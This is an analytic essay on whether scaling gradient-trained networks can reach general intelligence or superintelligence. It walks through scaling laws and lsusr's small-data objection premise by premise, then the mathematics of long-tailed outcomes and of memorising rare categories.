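# Can scaling produce superintelligence? The objection from small data and long-tailed outcomes

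## What the scaling hypothesis claims

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that neural networks trained by gradient descent need only more data and computing power to reach general intelligence and then superintelligence. Only a handful of researchers held this view in the early 2010s. By November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist had stated a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), writing that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

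In this debate, general intelligence means the ability to learn and perform nearly any cognitive task that people can. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive tasks. Other definitions exist, and the choice between them affects which systems count as intelligent. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compares two. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, while François Chollet defines it as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. A machine that matched every human skill, but only after reading thousands of times more than any person could, would be intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition but would score poorly on Chollet's because it needed so much experience to learn.

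Much of the resistance to the scaling hypothesis concerns gradient-trained networks. The pseudonymous writer lsusr raised the small-data objection on the online forum LessWrong in 2020 and 2021, arguing that these networks need too many examples, that some of the most important situations provide very few, and that a different learning algorithm will be needed to learn from them.

### Networks, training and loss

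A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are noise. During training, the network repeatedly makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and gradient descent changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would lower the error.

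A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, 1/10 gives 2.30, and 1/100 gives 4.61. The average over a long text is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Researchers prefer to measure it on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, because a model can lower its loss on familiar text by memorising it.

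The text itself supplies the correct answers for this task, so nobody has to label the data, and pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, can run on a large part of the internet. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem, a checker or judge scores the attempt, and gradient descent makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The compute of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. For pretraining, that is roughly six operations per parameter per token.

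### The scaling law

In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote it as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five quantities are constants that come out of the fit.

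E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of knowledge about language or the world can determine whether a stranger's next word will be "chocolate" or "cheese". The N term is the penalty for using a finite network. The D term is the penalty for training it on a finite sample for a finite number of steps, and it remains even if the network is infinitely large. The penalties shrink as powers of N and D, so each further reduction of the same size requires a larger increase in network size or data.

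The original constants were slightly off because the team's fitting software had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published graph and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test its own law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the new constants, its penalty for size is 0.081 and its penalty for data is 0.075, which gives a loss of 1.97. Multiplying both parameters and data by ten takes a hundred times the compute and reduces the penalties to 0.037 and 0.032, and the loss to 1.89.

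The formula can't be used to judge whether a 0.09 reduction in loss is large for a hundredfold increase in compute, because it has no term for what a model can do. Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, suggests how loosely loss and capability are connected. Gopher used about the same compute as Chinchilla, but it had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula puts Gopher's loss at 2.00, only 0.03 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

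The formula also describes completed runs better than it forecasts much larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's errors grow as the gap in compute widens between the models used to fit it and the model being predicted. Extending the curve to superintelligence means predicting across a very wide gap.

### Three claims under one name

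"Scaling works" can mean any of the following.

1. Loss falls predictably as parameters, data and compute grow.
2. Lower loss brings general abilities.
3. This continues until the abilities amount to superintelligence.

People conflate these three claims and treat evidence for the claim about loss as evidence for the other two. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish the first two. They call the claim about loss the weak scaling hypothesis. A loss curve that goes flat would refute it, but they find it uninteresting on its own, because the curve matters only if it bears on what models can do. Their strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They judge it unfalsifiable because its supporters do not say in advance which abilities will appear, or when.

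(The labels are a trap. Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essay that made the phrase popular, uses the same two words for something else. Gwern's strong version is that once a scalable architecture exists, one can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern's weak version, which the essay attributes to DeepMind, is that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece will scale. So a "weak" believer in Gwern's sense thinks something is missing from present methods, and a "weak" believer in Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's sense has no opinion on the matter.)

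The charge of unfalsifiability is fair, judging by how supporters of the scaling hypothesis have behaved. Gwern calculated the loss of a hypothetical GPT-4 to two decimal places, asked what such a model would learn to do, and answered "I don't know." Six years later, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

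Still, this charge is weaker than it seems, because researchers can test whether abilities in general follow loss even if they can't foresee a particular ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores were noisy or trendless, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or jumped suddenly. These results are bad for forecasting but less damaging to the claim that lower loss brings abilities, since a sudden jump is still an improvement with scale, even though it comes without warning.

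*Small-Scale Experiments*, a later paper from an overlapping group (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), builds on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that two models that learn from the same pretraining data and reach the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. This no longer holds if the models differ in their data or in their training after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models with downloadable weights and estimated that, at a fixed pretraining loss, their scores on a general capability index still rose about half as fast as the best such models were improving overall. Loss is therefore a good guide to ability among models that share their data and later training, but a much less reliable one when either differs.

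For the claim about superintelligence there is no comparable body of measurements, only extrapolation. Skalse, in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, mocks the extrapolation with an analogy to ladders. Ladders get you off the ground, and the height you reach grows in proportion to the material you use, so a large enough project should reach the moon. *Will scaling work?* (2023), a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, contains a partial answer. The Believer says networks had already acquired common sense and some early reasoning, and asks why a stubborn limit should sit exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning. This counts against predictions of a sudden limit but doesn't answer the ladder analogy, in which the builder simply runs out of material. Whether scaling is like that depends on how much data and compute further ability requires and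 how much people can supply.

### What is allowed to scale

The hypothesis is also ambiguous about what is being scaled. In the narrow version, today's training recipe is enough if scaled up. In the broad version, gradient-trained networks are enough when combined with whatever data, objectives and architectures help them scale. Skalse argues against a version somewhere between the two, which covers next-word predictors, perhaps with a somewhat different architecture and perhaps with "some extra thing" added.

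Reinforcement learning shows why one has to specify which version of the hypothesis is being judged. In 2023 developers typically pretrained a model and then tuned it comparatively lightly, mostly to make it helpful and polite. Patel's Skeptic pointed out that December that reinforcement learning brought out abilities a model already had, and that no one had shown how to raise the underlying abilities with it. Then in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other laboratories followed. Mowshowitz notes from OpenAI's published figures that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after the pretraining stage. The Next Web's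 *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* is consistent with that conclusion.

The narrow version of 2023, which held that the existing recipe would produce the next leaps in ability if it were only made larger, therefore failed as a forecast for those years. This doesn't settle whether enough pretraining would eventually have produced them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. The broad version was unaffected, because reinforcement learning adjusts the same parameters of the same networks by the same gradient descent, and it too improves with more compute. Sceptics who say that scaling needed a new ingredient and believers who say that it worked again are both accurately describing the same event.

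The broad version is hard to refute, but this is also a weakness, because it can accommodate nearly any success of any gradient-trained system. Evidence against it would have to show an ability that such networks fail to acquire at any affordable scale but that another kind of learner does acquire. lsusr proposes the ability to learn from little data.

### Why predicting text might produce intelligence

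The standard argument that a system trained to guess the next word could learn to do other things is that guessing well enough requires a model of whatever produced the words. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a 2023 interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote that a system good enough at guessing what comes next must have understood "the underlying reality" behind the text. Patel's Believer gives the example that a model has to grasp the gene-centred view of evolution to predict the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene*.

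Gwern describes how a language model's loss falls as it learns, measured in bits per character (the same quantity as before, but with base-two logarithms and counted per character). Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to occur together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. After that, even deep knowledge lowers the loss only slightly. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" does less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that chooses at random. Knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt, or that a character who died ten sentences ago should stay dead, lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. But a model can achieve these last reductions only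 by acquiring the knowledge, and Gwern concludes that the final bits require most of what people mean by intelligence.

Part of this rests on firm mathematics. A good predictor is also a good compressor. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a model's total surprisal on a text, in bits, is the length to which the text could be compressed with the model's help. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that next-token predictors are equivalent, up to a small constant, to compression algorithms that preserve the order of their inputs. The link between compression and intelligence rests instead on experiments. In one by Huang and colleagues, which Pass cites, models that compressed better also scored higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

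There is also direct evidence that predictors can build models of what underlies their data. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They found that the network represented the state of the board internally, and that this representation influenced which moves it predicted. But Othello is much smaller and more orderly than the internet, so the result doesn't show that predictors will build such models for everything a general intelligence would need.

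Patel's Skeptic objects that compressed knowledge is a product of intelligence, not intelligence itself. Einstein was clever because he could come up with relativity, and knowing it afterwards made him no cleverer. If gradient descent compressed the knowledge, the intelligence may lie in gradient descent rather than in the model. This is a good objection to treating knowledge as ability, but it is weaker against a model that learns new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, as GPT-3 already could to some degree.

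Skalse raises a different objection, to Gwern's comparison of models with people. Gwern estimated that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character and suggested that a model at that level would have to understand everything. But Skalse points to tests in which even GPT-1, a weak system, predicted next words more accurately than people do, so human-level prediction cannot be the threshold for human-level ability. The argument must either place the threshold beyond human performance, at a loss low enough that asking for the likeliest continuation would produce correct answers to hard questions, or assume that a near-perfect predictor will contain the components of intelligence for someone to extract.

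Skalse concludes that the argument from prediction still needs the premise that networks reach the required loss with a practical amount of data and compute. Suppose a program stores all its training text in a table, looks up whatever passage it receives, and returns the most common continuation. Given enough text and memory, its loss would also fall to the floor E. Nobody expects general intelligence from a lookup table, because almost every passage of substantial length is new, and the text needed to fill the table does not exist.

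Gwern thinks networks will learn general rules once there are too many cases to memorise. A network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so at first it stores them. But text from the whole internet contains far more sums than it can store, so past some point, Gwern argues, the most compact way to predict them all is to add.

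## The small-data objection, premise by premise

lsusr's objection concerns tasks that offer only a handful of examples, unlike Gwern's argument about addition, which depends on having many. lsusr first made the argument in *Small Data* (2020), then restated it in an August 2021 post of technical predictions about AI safety, this time explicitly against the scaling hypothesis.

The posts contrast self-driving, which has enormous amounts of data, with low-frequency trading, which has little because a fund holds its positions for weeks or months. A fund that trades once a month makes only 240 decisions in twenty years. Its results also have a long tail, meaning a few extreme outcomes dominate the total, and one terrible month can wipe out the profits of a hundred good ones. The fund can test a strategy against all 240 months and still not know how it would do in a crash unlike any of them.

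lsusr expects a "Bayesian reasoning machine" to succeed today's networks at such tasks. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called the prior, and multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what then happened. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a coin lands heads three times running. Someone who began by giving a two-headed coin a chance of 1 in 1,000 now gives it 0.8%, while someone who began at 1 in 2 gives it 89%. After twenty heads, both are at least 99.9% sure. Plentiful data makes up for a poor prior, but with three tosses the prior decides nearly everything. lsusr calls a situation "big data" when there is enough data to get away with weak priors, and "small data" when there isn't.

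lsusr has no doubt that scaling up today's systems will bring good self-driving cars, computer-generated propaganda and robot armies. lsusr also does not argue that superintelligence must be far away, since the hardware and data for it may already exist, with only the algorithm missing.

### The seven steps

Put in order, the two posts contain this argument:

1. General intelligence includes the ability to learn from small data.
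2. Gradient-trained systems rely on historical validation: their error on past data guides their training and serves as the measure of their success.
3. Historical validation fails when outcomes have a long tail.
4. So scaling these systems cannot solve the small-data problem.
5. Brains do solve it.
6. The priors people inherit are too small to explain how.
7. So brains run a different learning algorithm, and probably a simple one.

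If steps 1 and 4 are true, scaling alone will not produce general intelligence. The remaining steps explain why lsusr thinks something else could.

Step 2 covers held-out data too, because, as lsusr points out, the training examples and the test examples both come from the past.

lsusr uses the whole numbers to show how past data can mislead. Each number, taken in order, is scored 1 if its first digit is odd and 0 if it is even. The running average is 0.56 at 99, 0.78 at 199 and 0.52 at 299, and it keeps swinging like this forever. An estimate of the chance of an odd first digit, based on the numbers so far, therefore depends on where the count stops.

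This is a strange example to use against only one kind of learner, because there is no long-run average for a brain to find either. If the task is instead to say whether a given number starts with an odd digit, past cases are a good guide. The example also has no long tail, because every outcome is 0 or 1. Step 3 needs better support, and the mathematics of long tails can supply some.

### Exponential search spaces

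The 2020 post gives another argument for step 4. A learner has to search a space of possible answers, which often grows exponentially with the size of the problem, or faster. The data a computer can process grows more slowly, at most as the fourth power of the computer's size, because the computer occupies a limited region of space (three dimensions) for a limited time (one dimension). Data is therefore sparse in large problems. Learning from sparse data requires strong priors, but neural networks start with deliberately weak ones. lsusr concludes that big-data methods cannot, in general, handle small data.

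The growth rates are right, but a learner doesn't need one example per possible answer, because a single example can rule out half of them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, use a standard bound from learning theory. For a learner that picks any hypothesis that fits all its examples,

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

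where H is the number of hypotheses, m the number of examples and δ the probability that the bound fails. Take 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, which is about 10³⁰, and let δ be 1%. About 740 examples are then enough to guarantee an error below 10%. Squaring the number of hypotheses, to 2²⁰⁰, raises the requirement only to about 1,430. An exponentially growing search space is thus compatible with modest amounts of data, since what matters is its logarithm. (The bound assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and it counts all mistakes equally. It offers no comfort to a fund whose few mistakes are ruinous.)

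lsusr is on firmer ground when the space grows faster than exponentially. With seven yes/no inputs there are 128 possible cases and 2¹²⁸ rules for answering them. Show a learner 64 of the cases, and about 2 × 10¹⁹ rules still fit everything it has seen while disagreeing in every possible way about the other 64. A learner that chose among them at random would do no better than chance. Here strong priors really are necessary.

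But neural networks do have a bias toward simple rules. Mingard and colleagues trained small networks on this seven-input problem, and the networks did far better than chance when the true rule was simple. To find out why, the team set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which rule each setting produced. The number of possible rules doubles with each extra bit of complexity, but the probability that a random network produces any particular rule roughly halves, so the two effects cancel. The team then weakened this bias by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. The simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average rule, yet the networks did much worse on simple targets than before. Every version did badly on very complex targets.

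This is strong evidence against the claim that networks have weak priors, at least for small networks on a toy problem. The team saw a similar pattern on two standard image datasets. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found a bias toward simple sequences even in language models with random, untrained parameters. They also explain why this bias is useful. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible yes/no problems, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right. But nearly all of those problems have no pattern, while real data has patterns that make it compressible. Goldblum and colleagues argue that one flexible learner that prefers simple answers can therefore do well on both small and large datasets.

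lsusr has a reply to this, already present in the 2020 post: with very little data, "simple" is ambiguous. The sequence 1, 2, 3 might continue with 4, or with 5 if it comes from the Fibonacci numbers. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, and that length depends on what the programming language has built in. A commenter objected that changing the language alters the length by at most a fixed amount, however much data there is. That's true, and with a million numbers the fixed amount would hardly matter. With three numbers it can settle the answer, so lsusr's point survives.

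lsusr derives a "law" from this: an algorithm cannot work unsupervised on small data unless it is free to alter its own error function. The post gives no proof, and the law seems too strong. The three-number example requires a learner whose standard of simplicity can change with experience. Training changes a network's parameters, and so changes which answers it tends to give on the next problem, even though its error function stays the same.

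Another commenter questioned lsusr's definition of big data. Convolutional networks, whose design suits images, learn to classify photographs much better than plain networks do, although a large enough plain network could represent all the same functions. So even ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs, is not enough data to make the prior irrelevant, and by lsusr's definition it isn't big data. lsusr answered that programmers had written these priors in by hand, rather than the system creating them itself. This changes the objection from networks lacking strong priors to networks not producing their own, a claim that is harder to defend once a network has learned from a great deal of other data.

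Four years later, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offered a formal proof of a related and much bolder claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who has perfect samples of human behaviour and can use any learning method. She has to find a program of limited size that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. They prove that this is intractable, meaning that the resources required become astronomical as situations grow more complex.

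Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof, which treats the data as an arbitrary distribution even though human behaviour is highly structured. The same proof would imply that it is intractable to learn to classify ImageNet photographs, which networks do well, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Proving that no method can learn everything doesn't rule out learning some particular thing. lsusr's "in general" leaves the same gap, because big-data methods may fail on arbitrary problems with sparse data and still succeed on the ones people care about.

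### Where "cannot" goes too far

If steps 2 and 3 are both true, low error on past data doesn't guarantee that a system will perform well when outcomes have a long tail. But that doesn't mean the system will perform badly, because it may have a skill that tests on past data can't detect.

lsusr could answer that past error does more than grade a network, because gradient descent uses it to choose the parameters. A skill that hardly ever lowers the error gets hardly any encouragement. That is a better argument, but it needs an extra premise, namely that networks don't acquire the skill as a by-product of learning something else. The main reply in the comments on the 2021 post denies exactly that: predicting internet text already rewards a network for solving small-data problems that occur in the text.

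lsusr's own argument also contains a counterexample. Brains came from natural selection, which can only favour what worked in past environments. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction*, observes that blank slates don't learn and names natural selection as the obvious candidate for what designed our learning mechanisms. If so, a process that relied entirely on past success has already produced a learner that copes with small data. That took a very long time, and gradient descent may not be able to repeat it, but reliance on the past can't be the only reason.

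Another difficulty is that small data and long tails are different. A child who learns a new animal from two pictures is learning from small data without a long tail. An insurer may have data on millions of claims and still face a long tail, because a single disaster could cost more than all of them. Low-frequency trading has both, so it is a good example for lsusr but doesn't represent small-data problems in general. Step 3 is about long tails, so it can support step 4 at most for problems that have both small data and long tails.

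With that restriction, step 5 becomes much less obvious. People clearly learn new words and faces from a few examples, but it is harder to show that they can also predict long-tailed outcomes. lsusr says that people can predict once-per-century events, though "few of us can do it". A forecaster's record of successes is historical validation, and if such a record can't establish that a model has the skill, it can't establish that a person has it either. One could examine the forecaster's reasoning instead, but one could do the same for a model.

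The second half of the argument works by elimination. lsusr considers two explanations for how brains learn from so little data, a better algorithm or very good priors, and rejects the priors because the genome is too small to hold enough of them. This is valid only if there are no other explanations, but lsusr gives one in the 2020 post, which attributes the human ability to transfer learning, in which people use what they know from other contexts to shape their priors for a new problem. People learn these priors during their lives, so the priors don't have to fit in the genome, and a network could in principle learn them too. Gwern expects this in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, with networks "becoming more Bayesian as problems get harder", so that scaling itself would produce lsusr's machine.

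lsusr doubted in 2020 that feeding a network the whole internet would work, because the number of possible relationships in the data grows even faster than the data, and people would still have to choose what was relevant. This is the search-space argument again, and it has the same weakness.

The earlier steps don't imply that the algorithm is simple. lsusr presents this as a prediction, based on a "gut instinct" about the intelligence of rats, and allows that general intelligence might take centuries if evolved priors turn out to be very important.

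| Step | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General intelligence includes learning from small data | Mostly definition | Little could, though a system might surpass people at nearly everything else without it |
| 2. Gradient-trained systems rely on historical validation | Empirical | Training scores that stay valid for cases unlike any in the past, such as a proof checker's verdicts |
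| 3. Historical validation fails in long tails | Mathematical for some distributions, empirical for any real field | Models with the lowest past error also doing best on later extremes |
| 4. Scaling cannot solve the small-data problem | Inference, with a gap | A scaled network matching capable people on unfamiliar problems with few examples |
| 5. Brains solve it | Empirical | People losing their advantage once a network has the same background knowledge |
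| 6. Inherited priors are too small to explain how | Empirical | A little inborn structure accounting for most of the human advantage |
| 7. Brains run a different, probably simple algorithm | Inference by elimination, plus a guess | Gradient descent reaching human data efficiency, or brains relying on a patchwork of special mechanisms |

### Relatives of the argument

lsusr was not the first to argue for small data. Greco, Polonioli and Tagliabue (2019), in *Less (Data) Is More*, made a qualified case for it against what they saw as the overselling of big data, and favoured probabilistic programming, in which people write hypotheses as programs and the computer updates their probabilities. A more recent relative drops the word "cannot". In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel suggests defining intelligence as sample efficiency, that is, how little data a learner needs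 in a field before it becomes fluent and competent. Patel sees no clear sign that training has become much more efficient in this sense over the last few years, and attributes most of the improvement in AI to more and better data. This could be true even if scaling eventually succeeds, in which case the cost of small-data learning would be an enormous amount of data beforehand.

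## Long tails and why past data can mislead

Step 3 of lsusr's argument is that historical validation fails when outcomes have a long tail. Whether that is true depends on the kind of tail. The trading fund and the insurer face a long tail of magnitudes, in which a few extreme outcomes dominate the total. A long tail of categories consists of many kinds of case that are each rare but together common, like the unusual species in a large collection of bird photographs. Even specialists conflate the two. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, defines a long-tailed distribution by how slowly the probability of extreme values falls off, but uses this definition to explain a theory about rare categories.

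People also call an event long-tailed when they mean that nothing like it had happened before. The problem in that case is that conditions have changed, so the past no longer represents the present. lsusr's leading-digit sequence is an example.

### When a few outcomes dominate the total

The standard model of extreme magnitudes is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible outcome is 1, the chance that an outcome exceeds x is

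$$P(X > x) = x^{-\alpha}$$

The number α is the tail index, and a lower index means more extreme outcomes. An index of 1.16 produces the 80/20 rule, in which the largest fifth of outcomes make up 80% of the total.

Suppose a learner estimates the average outcome from n past cases. The expected number of cases above x is n times x^(-α), which equals one when x is n^(1/α), so the largest case is typically about that size. With an index between 1 and 2 the variance is infinite, and whether a case this large happens to turn up matters about as much as the variation in all the other cases put together. The total is therefore off by roughly n^(1/α). Dividing by n gives the error of the average:

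$$\text{error} \approx \frac{n^{1/\alpha}}{n} = n^{-(1-1/\alpha)} \approx n^{-0.14}$$

Halving this error takes about 150 times as much data. If the variance is finite, the error eventually shrinks as n^(-0.5), and four times as much data is enough. (At an index of 1 or below, the true average is infinite, so there is nothing for the estimate to settle on.)

If the losses of the fund with 240 monthly results follow the 80/20 rule, the worst 1 in 240 losses would make up 47% of everything it lost in the long run. A 240-month record contains one such loss on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Step 3 is therefore right for losses like these, because a strategy could do well on twenty years of data, including held-out years, while nearly half of its long-run losses were missing from the record.

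Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, estimates how many observations it takes to know an average as well as one would from 30 draws of a normal distribution, or bell curve. His estimates are 120 for a Student t distribution with an index of 3, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, 543 for a Pareto distribution with the same index, and more than a billion for the 80/20 Pareto, to which he gives an index of 1.14. These figures come from a quick approximation and are too high. Taleb's exact formula gives 44 for the Student case, and the n^(-0.14) rule gives about 200,000 for the 80/20 case. At one observation a month, the fund would still need over 16,000 years to collect 200,000.

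Ordinary market returns are much less extreme than the 80/20 rule would imply. Taleb notes that an index of 3 is common in finance, and in a Pareto distribution with that index, the worst 1 in 240 outcomes make up only 2.6% of the total. So lsusr's trading example is probably hard more because of scarce data and changing markets than because of long tails. But a fund can give itself a heavier tail than the market's by borrowing heavily, or by selling insurance against crashes, which earns a little in most months and loses a huge amount in a few. Taleb's cautionary example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after underestimating its tail risks.

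Long-tailed outcomes don't make a language model's loss hard to measure. Validation error is an average, and an average is reliable when no single error can be enormous. If a test marks each of 10,000 answers right or wrong, one answer can change the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Loss per token has no strict upper limit, but even blind guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 per token, so one token can hardly dominate an average over millions. The problem arises when the consequences of errors have a much heavier tail than the errors themselves. A model could misjudge the market equally badly in two different months, and the fund could lose 1% in the first and everything in the second. Step 3 therefore applies to some uses of a model, but not to the measurements behind the scaling laws.

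### When most kinds of case are rare

With a long tail of categories, the average error is easy to measure, but a good average can hide terrible performance on rare cases. Shalizi explains why in another notebook, *Learning Statistical Models Which Predict Well Across Many Rare Categories* (2023). Gradient descent lowers the average error, and each category affects that average in proportion to how common it is. If training stops once no small change to the model would lower the average by more than some threshold, a category ten times rarer than another can have ten times as much easy improvement left.

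The problem gets worse if the categories need different settings of the same parameters. In Shalizi's example, a majority group has 7/8 of the cases and a minority group has 1/8. Training ends at a compromise where a small further change would reduce the minority's error by seven times as much as it raised the majority's. Unlimited data would not change this, because the compromise already minimizes the average error. A larger network might change it if it has room to give each group its own parameters, which is one reason to expect scale to help with rare cases in particular.

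*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) calculates how much rare cases matter to overall accuracy. Feldman models a dataset as a mixture of many small categories, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. The learner doesn't know how common each category is and can't infer one category's label from the labels of the others. Feldman defines memorising an example as getting it right after training on it, when the learner would probably have got it wrong otherwise.

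Now consider a category that appears exactly once in the training data. It may be a freak that will practically never come up again, and then memorising it is useless. Or it may be one of thousands of mildly unusual categories that each turn up about once in a dataset of this size, and then it may well come up again. A single example doesn't reveal which. If the labels are correct, memorising a freak does no harm, so the best policy is to memorise every one-off. Feldman proves that, for every learning algorithm,

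$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of one-offs the learner gets wrong})$$

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a category, given that it has appeared exactly once.

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 categories and 50,000 training examples. The category frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common category is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their category. With ten equally common labels to choose from, a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner. The best possible learner still gets about 15% of new cases wrong, all in categories absent from the training examples, where it can only guess.

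There is decent experimental support for this. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang searched standard image datasets for pairs of unusual, similar-looking pictures, with one in the training set and one in the test set. Deleting the training picture made networks much more likely to get the test picture wrong. Privacy-protecting training, which prevents a network from memorising individual examples, also lowers accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, Feldman cites 82.7% accuracy with such a method and 92.8% without. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and a later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts the results as corroboration. According to the survey, it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets, and memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong. Mislabelled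 and rare pictures look the same during training, so a network that memorises useful rare examples will also memorise mislabelled ones.

These results count against the idea that gradient-trained networks need many examples of everything, since they can make use of a single example. The benefit is modest, because in Feldman's model the network only extends the label to other cases in the same narrow category. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples also help a network handle new combinations of rare features. If so, a network could do well on some kinds of cases it had never seen.

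### Scaling as progress along the tail

A long tail of categories may also explain why scaling laws exist. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that what a network learns comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each a fact or a skill that the network either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful in almost every sentence and others hardly ever, and a well-trained network learns the most frequently useful ones first.

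If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(-(1+a)), then the loss that remains after learning the first n skills is proportional to the combined frequency of all the rest:

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+a)} \approx \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

L∞ is the loss after learning every skill, so it corresponds to E in the scaling law. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, N, and the penalty for a finite network shrinks as N^(-a), which is the N term of the scaling law. For the data term, suppose a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill. The rarest skill it can learn from D examples then appears exactly that many times, so n is proportional to D^(1/(1+a)) and the data penalty shrinks as D^(-a/(1+a)).

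Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to check that this could happen. It mixed 500 subtasks, each of which asked whether the sum of a different set of three bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. On any one subtask, the network made no visible progress for a while and then learned it rather suddenly. It generally learned the more common subtasks earlier. The average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, as a power law. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with abilities that arrive suddenly, which is why it has been so hard to forecast abilities from loss.

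The evidence from real language is weaker. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. The theory can explain this only if most tokens depend on several skills. The team also took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted well and grouped them by which parameters mattered to each prediction, hoping that each group would correspond to a skill. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the group sizes should have fallen along a line with a slope of -1.08. The measured slope was -1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That is consistent with the theory, but also with any value of a from 0.04 to 0.44.

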